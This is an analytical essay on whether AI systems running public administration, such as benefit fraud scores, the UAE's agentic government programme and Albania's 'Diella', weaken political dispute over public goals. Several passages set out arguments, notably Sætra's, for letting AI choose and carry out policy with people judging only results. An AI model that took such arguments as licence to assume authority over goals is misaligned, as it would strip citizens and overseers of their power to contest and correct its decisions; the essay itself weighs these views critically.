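# Does AI-run administration weaken political dispute over public goals?

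## What administrative AI is and why dispute matters to public goals

Administrative AI is software that makes or steers official decisions, such as whom a tax office audits, which benefit claims an agency checks or who wins a public contract. It ranges from decades-old programs that only do arithmetic to new systems that can take a case from application to decision letter without an official handling the file. Most public argument about such software concerns accuracy and bias, meaning whether it treats individuals correctly. Critics also fear that software built to serve one fixed version of a goal will leave less room for political contestation, the open dispute over what public goals should be and how to weigh them. Citizens disagree about what their governments should pursue, and governments revise their goals partly because people argue about them in elections, parliaments, courts,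 the press, street protests and the agencies themselves.

Suppose a part-time cleaner claims income support. Each month the benefit agency's software scores every claimant's risk of fraud. The cleaner's score is above the threshold at which the agency acts, so the agency stops the payment and asks for six months of bank statements. The cleaner has done nothing wrong, so this is a false positive.

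The cleaner might dispute the facts, because the agency's records still show a former partner at the same address, though that partner moved out in March. The cleaner might also accept every fact on file but dispute the rule, arguing that irregular working hours, which raise the score, are no good reason to suspect anybody, or that no score should stop a payment before an official has read the file. Or the cleaner might dispute the aim. The stated goal, the aim that a law or minister gives for the policy, is to reduce benefit fraud. Someone could reasonably think that the agency should put its effort into finding people who are entitled to money and never claim it, or that it should accept slightly more fraud to avoid leaving honest people unable to pay the rent.

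A caseworker can correct an address, which changes one file. Changing the rule takes a senior official or a judge, and it changes the outcome for everyone with irregular hours. A minister or a parliament sets the aim. An individual challenge is one person's attempt to have a decision about them explained, reviewed or reversed. Such a challenge can easily correct the facts, but it only sometimes changes the rule and hardly ever changes the aim. The levels do overlap. Four hundred wrong addresses in one city are evidence of a bad rule, and a rule that stops payments before anyone asks questions already reflects a judgment about how much hardship is acceptable. Contestability is the degree to which people can effectively challenge a decision, the rule behind it or the goal behind the rule. It can be high at one level and almost absent at another.

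### Rules, scores and agents

The difficulty of each dispute depends partly on the kind of software. The oldest kind follows fixed rules that people wrote in advance. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and raised a debt from the difference. Fixed rules can be harsh or unlawful, but someone chose every step, so a claimant who obtains the rules can challenge each one.

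Nobody writes a machine-learned score in that sense. Developers give a program old cases with known outcomes, and the program finds the combination of characteristics that best separates the fraud cases from the rest. The city of Rotterdam used such a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Suppose the cleaner learns that irregular hours raised the score and asks why they should. The only answer is that irregular hours were correlated with findings of fraud in the old cases, and no official ever had to defend that correlation as a reason. People still choose the target (the measurable quantity that the system predicts in place of the stated goal) and the threshold, so there is still human judgment to dispute, but it is less directly connected to the letter that the cleaner receives.

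An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes an instruction in ordinary language, works out the steps and carries them out using other software. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs in the United Arab Emirates runs about 140 such assistants, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). An agent could open the cleaner's file, request the bank statements, read them, decide the claim and write the letter. The rule is then the instruction as the model interprets it, and the model may apply it slightly differently to two similar claimants. Agents can also draft strategies and policy papers, which a payment formula or a fraud score cannot do, so their work is much closer to setting the policy's aim.

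Many systems combine these kinds, such as when a learned score triggers a fixed rule. Any of them may also include human review, in which an official checks the output before or after it takes effect.

### How far delegation has gone

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, has the most sweeping plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making", and Sheikh Mohammed added that AI would evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time. According to the same announcement, the government will assess ministers and directors general for two years on how well and how fast they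 adopt the programme, which gives officials with doubts a career reason to keep quiet.

The plan then spread quickly. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, and told each ministry to form a team under its minister to set targets and indicators, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. At a retreat for more than 400 officials that month, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of carrying out the project, described five tracks of work. One covers human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit, Aletihad reported. Another is meant to make complex decisions ten times faster and improve their accuracy and quality by 100 per cent. By August the project had expanded to strategy, foresight and policy, under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's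 *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In September the Cabinet acquired an AI adviser, as Al Amir reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*.

On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved the full strategy, together with FedAI, a shared system through which ministries get models and tools. Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*, lists targets that include at least halving the time needed to complete operations and develop strategies, and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. Two days later the government named its first 17 technology partners. It is harder to establish how much of this is already running. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, counts four working agents unveiled in May and 50 federal entities that began 90-day sprints in June to build their own. None of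 these announcements gives the share of decisions that agents now take.

It is also unclear how much human review will remain. Al Gergawi wants the federal government's 80,000 employees to have the productive capacity of 800,000. If each official is responsible for ten times as much work, they seem unlikely to check each decision carefully.

The April and May announcements contain very little about how to challenge an agent's decision. The May meeting approved the drafting of a law on AI in health care, which will cover legal liability and patient rights. But neither announcement describes an appeal, a duty to explain or a right to reach an official for a resident whose licence or permit an agent refuses. The country's courts can hear cases against administrative decisions, but the government has not explained how such a case would work when an agent made the decision. Experts made a similar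 complaint in June in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026), warning that governance has to move from policy documents into operational controls.

People have even fewer ways to dispute the aim. The United Arab Emirates bans political parties, and its Federal National Council only advises. The Emirati case may show how much work a state can hand to AI agents, but it is a poor test of whether doing so weakens political dispute, because there was so little open dispute over federal goals beforehand.

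Delegation to AI has caused far more argument in Albania, although the country has delegated far less. On 12 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an AI-generated figure, as a "minister" in the new cabinet to tackle corruption, according to CP24's *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). Diella had launched that January as a virtual assistant. Rama promised that public tenders would now be "100 percent free of corruption". Channels Television's *Experts Question Albania's AI-Generated Minister* reports technical, political and ethical objections to that claim. Legally, Rama is responsible for Diella under a presidential decree, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* explains, and he gave the avatar the floor in parliament.

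More than a year later, the government had not yet built the procurement system that Diella is supposed to run on. By mid-November 2026, Rama was saying that work on it was ready to start, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a page from the Albanian government's press service, the Media and Information Agency. Under the plan, Diella would oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, and would compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers. People would still make the decisions, which is a long way from the original promise.

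Official start dates conflict. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, spoke of the autumn of the following year. An October 2026 Abc News headline, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj*, had her promising a start within the autumn. Rama's November account fits the later date better.

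Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the appointment in the Constitutional Court. They asked it to annul the parts of the president's decrees that concern Diella, arguing that these created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or in law. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. The court's statement, printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), begins with the principle that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible for them.

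The statement then explains why the court could not take the case further. The court can review acts that lay down general rules, but found that these provisions could affect only the prime minister. It can settle conflicts between branches of the state, but the members of parliament were not party to one. It can also review the appointment of constitutional office-holders, but it did not consider Diella one.

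So the opposition lost without getting a full answer on whether a government may organise itself this way. The ruling may still help a company that loses a tender, because it implies that some human office must answer for the decision. Such a company can already complain to Albania's Public Procurement Commission and then go to the administrative courts. Nobody can yet know how well those complaints will work against a specification that software drafted. The opposition can still contest, in parliament and at elections, whether Albania should buy things this way at all.

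### Why dispute might make a goal legitimate

This matters only if keeping public goals open to argument has some value. One common view is that argument gives goals legitimacy, which means that people have reason to accept a decision or goal even when they disagree with it.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), traced legitimacy to two sources. A choice can deserve acceptance because it reflects what the people want, as expressed through their participation (input legitimacy), or because it solves common problems effectively (output legitimacy). Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added "throughput", the quality of the procedure in between, including its accountability, transparency and openness to the people affected. Schmidt also noted that more participation can partly make up for weaker results, and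 better results for less participation. Good procedure makes up for neither, though bad procedure can spoil people's faith in both.

In the cleaner's case, an elected parliament passed the law against benefit fraud, and fraud may have fallen, but the procedure failed. An explanation and a quick appeal would partly repair the procedure without increasing participation. A government could give every claimant an excellent appeal and still leave no effective way to argue that the agency is pursuing the wrong goal.

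Philip Pettit values dispute because he thinks it protects freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines domination as living under a power that can interfere with you as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him but who is still unfree. On this view, elections alone can't stop a state from dominating its citizens, who also need a standing ability to contest what it does. That requires decisions based on considerations people can argue with, a channel for objections, and a forum that hears the objections and can act on them. Machine-learned scores have trouble meeting the first requirement, as in the cleaner's case. Agents might do better because they can explain decisions in plain language, but only if the explanation matches what actually drove the decision.

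In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argued for moving some decisions, including criminal sentencing, further from elected politicians, partly because popular passion distorts them. His view could also allow administrative AI if people kept real power to contest it. But it rules out a system that nobody can challenge, even one that is accurate and built with good intentions, because people would be subject to unchecked power, as they are under a kind master.

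Pettit hopes that contestation will push policy towards interests that citizens share, but Chantal Mouffe, in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), doubts that policy can ever settle on such interests. However a society weighs fraud against hardship, somebody loses, and not because they misunderstood the evidence. In her view, democracy's task is to keep the losers involved as adversaries who may win next time, so that neither side comes to treat the other as an enemy to be destroyed. If she is right, calling the settlement technical does not end the conflict. Mouffe's *On the Political* (2005) also blames the centrist consensus of the 1990s for part of the rise of right-wing populism. That causal claim is hard to test, and economic change or immigration might explain as much. Her more basic point, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that a goal should remain visibly somebody's choice, which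 opponents can hope to reverse. Michael Livermore's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that the friction among officials inside government is also worth protecting.

On a serious rival view, good results are enough to make rule legitimate. The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), treats political arrangements as tools to be judged by their consequences, so if another arrangement reliably did better for people, we should prefer it. Daniel A. Bell's *The China Model* (2015) defends choosing top leaders for ability and performance instead of by popular vote. Such views can support technocracy, which is rule by experts or technical method in matters otherwise settled by politics. The Emirati programme is also presented mostly in terms of results, with promises of speed, accuracy and better services. The view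 has common sense behind it, since someone who has waited nine months for a disability payment may care much more about getting it next week than about who gets to debate the aims of disability policy.

Judging a government by its results requires somebody to decide what counts as a good result. A promise to improve the accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent assumes that there is a right output to compare them with. For a tax calculation there usually is. But suppose the benefit agency halves fraud and doubles the number of honest people whose payments it stops by mistake. The cleaner and the minister disagree about whether that is a good result, and more measurement will not settle it. The results view seems strongest where nearly everyone shares the goal and can see whether the government has met it. Clean tenders in Albania come fairly close to that, but weighing fraud against hardship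 does not. Legitimacy that rests on results is also fragile. Scharpf argued in *Monetary Union, Fiscal Crisis and the Preemption of Democracy* (2011) that the euro crisis had badly damaged the European Union's claim to legitimacy through results, when it had little legitimacy from participation to fall back on.

### What would count as erosion

"Weakens political dispute" is so vague that almost any evidence could seem to support it, so it helps to define it first. Administrative AI weakens political dispute if at least one of three things happens, compared with the officials and procedures it replaced.

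AI-run administration could weaken political dispute in one way by reducing the number of disputes that reach the people who set goals. Caseworkers who once told their managers that a rule was hurting people may no longer see the cases, and complaints that used to reach legislators may end in an automated reply. A researcher could look for this change in parliamentary questions, press coverage, internal objections and court cases. A fall in complaints would not be enough evidence on its own, since a system that makes fewer mistakes should produce fewer complaints.

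Political dispute can also weaken when people keep challenging decisions but only over individual errors. The cleaner gets the address corrected and the payment restored, as do thousands of others, but nobody with power over the rule or the aim has to defend either. This is easy to miss because, from the outside, it can look like a healthy appeals system with a high success rate.

In the last form, a goal stays in force after its opponents have won. A parliament votes for a new aim or a court strikes down a rule, but the agency carries on as before because a contract ties it to the old system, or because no one on the staff remembers how to do the work another way. This would be the most serious form, and probably the easiest to prove, because researchers could date the critics' win and inspect the system afterwards.

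A government that hears the arguments against its aim and keeps the aim has not weakened political dispute, because losing is a normal part of dispute. AI-run administration also has to be compared with how agencies actually worked before it. Some agencies ignored complaints for decades without any software, and in an agency like that a written target might even give critics something definite to attack.

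## Arguments that serving a stated goal shuts out dispute about it

The term "algorithmic regulation" seems to have started as a complaint about slow government. In September 2011 Tim O'Reilly, a computer-book publisher and technology investor, wrote a post (later reprinted on Tim McCormick's website) about a $7.6 billion programme to help American homeowners escape foreclosure. After 18 months it had helped only about 7,500 of them, while banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million homes. O'Reilly argued that the government should have set a goal for the number of mortgages to relieve, left the banks to meet it, and spent its own effort testing the results.

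O'Reilly developed this into a general scheme in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter in the 2013 collection *Beyond Transparency*. Officials begin with "a deep understanding of the desired outcome" and measure in real time whether they are achieving it. Algorithms, which O'Reilly defines as sets of rules, make adjustments as new data arrive. People periodically analyse in more depth whether the algorithms are correct and perform as expected. Spam filters and checks for credit card fraud already work this way. O'Reilly's best example among public bodies is the central bank, which adjusts the money supply to steer inflation and interest rates. People complain about particular decisions of the US Federal Reserve, but O'Reilly thinks most accept the arrangement because the desired outcomes are clear and the data are public.

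Under the scheme, laws should state goals, rights, outcomes, authorities and limits, broadly enough to last. Regulations spell out how to carry out the laws, and officials should update them constantly, as programmers do with code. For example, a law might require safe roads, and software could then adjust the speed limit to traffic and weather.

O'Reilly's scheme has obvious attractions. A fixed speed limit is a crude way to make roads safe, and few people would defend a relief programme that reaches 7,500 homeowners in 18 months. But the scheme's periodic review covers only the algorithms. A legislature could still amend the law to change the intended outcome, but the scheme includes no step for asking it to do so.

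The central bank also supports O'Reilly's argument less well than he suggests, because people do dispute what central banks are for. US law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, and sometimes it can have more of one only by accepting less of the other. New Zealand's parliament added an employment goal to its central bank's inflation goal in 2018, then removed it in December 2023 after a change of government. In O'Reilly's favour, the New Zealand case also suggests that political dispute over a goal can continue after technicians are given the job of meeting it.

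Someone also has to turn the law's words into code. On the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, legal scholar Nathalie Smuha asks who should have the authority to do this, and how to ensure that the code follows the intention of the legislature rather than that of the executive or the company that builds the system. The goal of "safe roads", for example, does not specify how many minutes of delay are worth one injury avoided. Whoever picks that number probably does so without a vote, even though O'Reilly's division of labour assigns the choice to the law.

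### Morozov's reply

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, answered O'Reilly in *The rise of data and the death of politics* (2014). Morozov points out that nearly everyone wants health, education and security, and that political argument used to concern how to provide them, for instance through the market or the state. He thinks the choice of method often shapes what people end up pursuing. For example, Italy's *redditometro*, or income meter, compares what people spend with the income they declare. It may catch a shopkeeper who hides some of the takings, but it is useless against very rich families who move money offshore or get generous exemptions written into the law. A tax office that relies on it could easily come to treat evasion as something that shopkeepers do. Morozov thinks intelligence agencies did something similar with terrorism when they stopped connecting it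 to history and foreign policy and treated it only as a matter of spotting threats in data.

Morozov also compares algorithmic regulation to the homeostat, a device that the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built from four connected bomb control units. When one unit failed, the others regrouped to keep the output steady. The comparison is useful because such a system treats every disturbance as something to compensate for. If claimants protest outside a benefit office and appointments fall behind, scheduling software can move the appointments to another office, but it cannot register that the protesters want a different policy.

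The tax example supports a weaker claim than the one Morozov makes. A parliament could order the tax office to build a system that looks for offshore holdings, and human inspectors can also chase shopkeepers and leave the rich alone. But the example does show how much a stated goal can leave open. The choice of data, rather than the goal of reducing tax evasion, settled whose evasion mattered. Morozov also claims that enthusiasm for efficiency has weakened people's ability to question methods at all, but he supports this causal claim with striking anecdotes and no evidence that people questioned methods more before.

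### No right answer to learn from

The political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger make a more careful argument, aimed mainly at machine-learned systems. It runs roughly as follows:

- A machine-learned system improves by comparing its results with a standard that people fixed beforehand.
- Where people hold competing and legitimate views, nobody has a standard that shows which public goals are correct.
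- Democratic politics is largely a process of deciding what the goals should be, and later revising them.
- So a system that optimises for a goal cannot do the work of democratic politics.

A bank that trains a model on old loans knows which borrowers repaid. Data scientists call such known answers the ground truth. No comparable record exists for whether abortion should be legal, or for how many honest claimants an agency may inconvenience to catch one fraudster. Even when most people share a goal, such as reducing crime, it can take years to tell whether a policy worked, and voters judge the result partly by which party they support. Political decisions also tend to come up in new circumstances, so a model has few earlier cases to learn from.

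I think most defenders of administrative AI could accept all of this.

Optimising cannot replace argument about goals, but it does not follow that optimising prevents that argument. König and Wenzelburger themselves consider AI systems appropriate once politicians have settled the goal, provided that the goal is fairly stable and the cases are similar. Some Danish municipalities, for instance, predict where elderly residents will need help. Even in these cases conflict tends to return, because officials must still decide what to measure and politicians may want flattering figures. Before the 2015 Expo, for example, politicians interfered with Milan's dashboard of city data to make the city look better.

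AI agents complicate the premise about learning, because they can draft objections to their own instructions and suggest other goals. If democratic learning only meant finding better ideas about what to want, agents might do much of it. But the philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues in *Governance of Algorithms* (2025) that democracy's legitimacy ultimately rests on citizens having the power to decide, however well or badly they use it. On that view, even an excellent proposal from an agent changes nothing until people with the authority to do so adopt it. This seems a firmer basis for the argument than any claim about what machines can learn.

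O'Reilly's defenders could also easily repair the scheme by having goals revised on a schedule. A parliament could write an expiry date into the law, so that the benefit agency's goal lapses every five years unless members vote to renew it. This would add the review that O'Reilly's scheme lacks, and many programmes run by people never get such a review.

It would probably help, but members could review only what the agency had recorded. If the software tracks money recovered and cases closed, they will see five years of those figures, but not how many people fell behind on the rent after a false positive, unless somebody thought to count them. People often learn what they should have counted only by handling cases.

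### Ends that people discover along the way

Planners noticed this difficulty long before machine learning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called many social problems "wicked", meaning that they have no definitive formulation, no clear point at which the work is finished and no final test of a solution. In one of their examples, poverty, someone who blames a weak regional economy will want investment, while someone who blames a lack of skills will want training. Neither can fully state the problem without already favouring a solution.

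In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how officials choose policies without first ranking their values. Under the textbook method, officials would rank their values and then look for the policy that served those values best. Lindblom thought hardly anyone could do this. An official may not know how much inflation to accept in exchange for lower unemployment, yet still be able to choose between two budgets that differ slightly in their effects on both. In Lindblom's account, officials choose the value and the policy at the same time. People who disagree about values can also agree on a policy for different reasons.

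In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), the philosopher Henry Richardson argued that agencies cannot simply look for the best means to a law's aims, because legislatures pass laws with vague and conflicting aims. Agencies have to work out what the aims mean, and the aims change as they do so. Richardson wanted the public to take part in that reasoning, because officials who did it alone could come to dominate everyone else.

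Put together, these writers supply an argument against fixing the goal first:

- Software can pursue a goal only if someone specifies it before the work starts.
- On many questions, people learn what they want only by comparing actual options and seeing whom each one hurts.
- When software compares the options and picks one, the people with a say over the goal never go through that comparison.
- So the goal stays as it was when people knew least about it.

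Caseworkers who read fifty files of people with irregular working hours might conclude that the agency should focus on deliberate deception and stop pursuing late paperwork, even though the minister's instruction to reduce fraud covered both. When a machine-learned score does the sorting, nobody has occasion to reach that conclusion. İbrahim Hatipoğlu's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* applies this idea to systems in use, including an algorithm at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that flagged about 200,000 housing benefit claims for review. Two-thirds of the high-risk referrals turned out to be legitimate. A better model could lower that share, but the department would still have to decide what share to tolerate and how to weigh protecting public money against treating poor people as suspects.

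In February 2014 McCormick put the wicked-problems objection to O'Reilly on Twitter, and asked what the goal would be if San Francisco regulated its housing this way. O'Reilly replied that being unable to solve every problem is no reason to ignore techniques that work better on others. That is fair, because much government work, such as paying a fixed pension to everyone over a certain age, is not a wicked problem.

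A problem can look simple until someone starts work on it. O'Reilly's foreclosure example seems to need only a target number of mortgages to relieve, but he adds in brackets that it would be better still to set the conditions that justify changing a loan. Setting those conditions would mean deciding whether someone who borrowed recklessly deserves the same help as someone who lost a job, and Americans disagreed bitterly about that.

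The weakest premise is that people never go through the comparison. Software can prepare it for them. Innerarity describes New York City's system for assigning pupils to schools, which can prioritise either families' preferences or a balanced social mix. The city could run it both ways, publish the results, and let parents and councillors argue over the two lists of schools. They would probably learn more about what they wanted than from a debate about "choice" and "cohesion". The argument therefore counts mainly against letting software make the choice. It is strongest against an AI agent that drafts a strategy and makes a single recommendation, because officials may never see the options it rejected.

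Human bureaucracies also ignore dissent, and many stopped learning long ago. Gordon Bruce, a former chief information officer of Honolulu, told O'Reilly that when he tried to make changes there, staff said the changes were against the law. When he asked to see the law, they said it was a regulation, and when he asked to see the regulation, it turned out to be a policy someone had introduced twenty years earlier. Nobody in that office was discovering new ends while choosing means. Liberal Currents' *Governing by Algorithm* makes the more general point that caseworkers, planners and police departments have always made decisions far from public deliberation. Lindblom, too, conceded that some interests have no agency powerful enough to look after them.

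This reply seriously weakens any argument that assumes office staff reflect on every file. Still, Bruce learned from only a few questions that the rule was soft, and then he could change it. Whether he could have done the same with a rule inside a purchased system would depend on who could read the system and who had the right to alter it.

### Officials who argue, delay and refuse

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is less concerned with what officials learn than with what they can stop. The usual theory of government treats officials as agents who should carry out their principal's wishes as faithfully as possible. Writing in The Regulatory Review, Livermore rejects this even when the principal is an elected legislature. Officials who raise objections and judges who block orders slow down the exercise of power, and he thinks a liberal state depends on them.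 His argument has this structure:

- Officials who object, delay or refuse give people inside the state a way to contest what it does.
- Software carries out its instructions without objecting.
- Automation replaces those officials and creates no other place for objections.
- So automation removes a site of contestation and concentrates power in whoever writes the instructions.

Livermore does not oppose all administrative AI. He would reserve the word "algocracy" for systems that support institutions in which people still argue with each other, and he calls a state without such argument an "algoarchy". He thinks human review does not prevent algoarchy if the reviewers are isolated workers in cubicles who click "approve". He worries about caseworkers who can no longer respond to a disabled claimant's circumstances, and about permit officials who can no longer consider a neighbourhood's informal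 complaints.

He concedes that Albania's plan to use AI in public procurement may be defensible, because corruption there is a recognised problem and comparing bids looks fairly technical. But he notes that an official who steers contracts to an emerging community may be helping to bring it into politics, which differs from paying off a cousin, and software may not be able to tell the two apart. This is not his most convincing example, because a losing bidder may not be able to tell them apart either, and a government that wants to support such communities can write the preference into its tender rules and defend it in public.

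Language models can refuse instructions, so the premise that software never objects does not fully hold for AI agents. But the developer largely determines in training what a model will refuse, and the same model in every office will tend to refuse the same things. Some of the power to refuse would move from thousands of officials to a supplier, so a model's ability to refuse does little to address Livermore's worry about concentration.

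Official resistance can also thwart elected majorities. County registrars in the American South spent decades delaying and refusing Black citizens who tried to register to vote, and many continued after Congress passed laws against it. In 1965 Congress authorised federal examiners to register voters in their place. The registrars had talked back to their superiors and dragged their feet, as Livermore's officials do. A program that registered every eligible applicant would have been a great improvement. The security expert Bruce Schneier is known for defending friction, but Schneier on Security's *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier* also warns that friction is not always desirable in a democracy, since language barriers keep some citizens out of political debate.

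Officials add to political dispute when they object to a rule openly, but not when they quietly obstruct it. A caseworker who writes to the minister that a rule is cutting off honest people gives the minister, and perhaps later a court or a newspaper, an objection to respond to. A caseworker who leaves a file in a drawer may help or harm one claimant, but nobody ends up arguing about the rule. A government could preserve open objection after automating by keeping some staff on ordinary cases and giving them a right to report problems upwards, though it would lose some of the savings.

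Livermore's point about concentrated power doesn't depend on officials being wise. A minister who needs four thousand caseworkers to carry out an order has to keep most of them willing, and that rules out some orders. Automation removes this limit for good and terrible orders alike. The limit probably matters most where courts and elections are weak, since little else would stop a terrible order there. Livermore offers no way to estimate how often the limit protects people from bad government and how often it only keeps them waiting.

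### A defence of AI technocracy

Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI should have the power to choose and carry out policy in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs if three premises hold. First, politics exists primarily to find a society's fundamental moral values, by which people should then judge policies. Second, governments should adopt the policies that best serve those values. Third, AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in those areas.

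Sætra sets technical questions aside by imagining a "magical decision box" of unknown origin and asks whether a society should use it. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it has outperformed human experts at achieving the goals, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it arrives at its policies.

Sætra considers five objections to AI-run administration. One is that people need full political participation to live well. He replies that few people take much part now and that philosophers disagree about how much participation matters. Another is that people will not accept a government in which they have no part. Sætra answers that they would still decide the values and might take part more than they do today. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design the algorithm for a food donation service. Their involvement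 made the service more efficient and its results seem fairer to them. Sætra also argues that a blanket ban on computers making decisions that affect human wellbeing would rule out even brake assistance in cars. On accountability, he says that a human council or the system's makers could answer for what the system does.

The remaining objection is that nobody understands how the AI reaches its decisions. Sætra replies that people can judge it by its results, as politicians already do with experts whose reasoning they can't follow. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* partly supports him. It disputes the philosopher John Danaher's claim that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate, arguing that opacity does so only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public.

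Sætra's defence requires that people keep democratic control over fundamental values and the direction of society, and that the system be monitored and can be scaled back. These conditions largely answer König and Wenzelburger's objection, because Sætra never asks the box to say which goals are right. They are a much weaker answer to Lindblom's. Sætra thinks politics would become easier to join if it dealt only with fundamental values. But nearly everyone can agree on security, fairness and prosperity, and people find out how far they disagree when a particular policy makes them give up some of one for another. If the box chooses the policies, citizens may have plenty of opportunities to take part but little to argue about. Much of Sætra's case also depends on whether wicked problems are open to this kind of optimisation, which he admits remains to be seen.

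Sætra has since given more weight to the opposing arguments. According to the University of Oslo, he argues that people who value human involvement in politics may need to develop new and stronger defences of it. He also warns against careless talk of "democratic" AI.

More hopefully, new systems may provoke the disputes that critics fear losing. Boston Review (2024) discusses the work of Josh Simons, who thinks political debates about machine learning could "reanimate democracy". The Albanian opposition's court case over Diella might be a small example, though it arose partly because the government gave its software a name, a face and a ministerial title, which a fraud score in a benefit office does not have.

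### The November 2026 dispute among AI companies

Sætra wrote that readers could ignore his paper until AI reached the ability it assumes. By late 2026, people who run AI companies were arguing in public about what to do when that happened. On 25 November, Madison Mills of Axios reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also included remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people will want to turn safety-critical cases over to AI. He had also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

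Rivals disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, Amanda Castro reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on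 AI and free will* (2026), Mills quotes Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that nobody had voted to build machines to replace people.

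Amodei's distinction resembles O'Reilly's division between laws and code. It works well for a car, because the passenger still picks the destination, but public administration is harder to classify. An agent that takes the cleaner's claim from application to decision letter has completed a task. If the agency uses the same agent and threshold for every claim in the country, those settings also determine how many honest people lose their income so that the state can catch fraud, and deciding that number is part of governing.

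## How a policy goal becomes a target, a score and a threshold

A minister can tell a benefit agency to reduce fraud, but a machine-learned system needs more exact instructions. Before it can score claims, people have to decide what it should predict, which old cases it should learn from and how bad each kind of mistake is. They also have to decide how high a score must be before the agency acts, what the agency then does, and how to tell whether the system works. The law against benefit fraud usually leaves most of these decisions open.

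### From the minister's instruction to the claimant's letter

An agency looking for benefit fraud tends to start by choosing a target. Fraud means deliberate deception, but benefit databases don't record what a claimant intended, so the agency needs something it can count, such as convictions or serious overpayments. Convictions are rare and depend on which cases prosecutors take up. Overpayments are easier to count, but some happen because a claimant misread a form or the agency made a mistake. If the agency picks overpayments, it will investigate some people who deceived nobody and record those cases as successes.

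*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example from police hiring. A force that wants good officers could have a program predict how many arrests each applicant would make. The force would then hire applicants who would make many arrests and pass over those who would build trust with the neighbourhood.

Technical staff often have a lot of say over the target. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), which draws on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team, describes turning broad aims into measurable ones as a matter of discretion. Teams sometimes adopt one version of a problem even when another looks ethically better. A public agency probably works much the same way, with analysts or a supplier proposing a target and a manager approving it. Outsiders can see the choice only if the agency publishes its technical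 documents.

The same people usually choose the training data, within the limits of what the agency has kept and what privacy law allows. They also choose whom to score, which *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats as part of defining the problem. The main difficulty is that the agency knows the outcome only for people it investigated. If inspectors spent ten years visiting people with irregular hours, the files will contain many overpayments to such people and very few to salaried claimants, whom nobody checked. Outsiders may be able to get a list of the variables, but they can rarely get the records, because those contain personal data.

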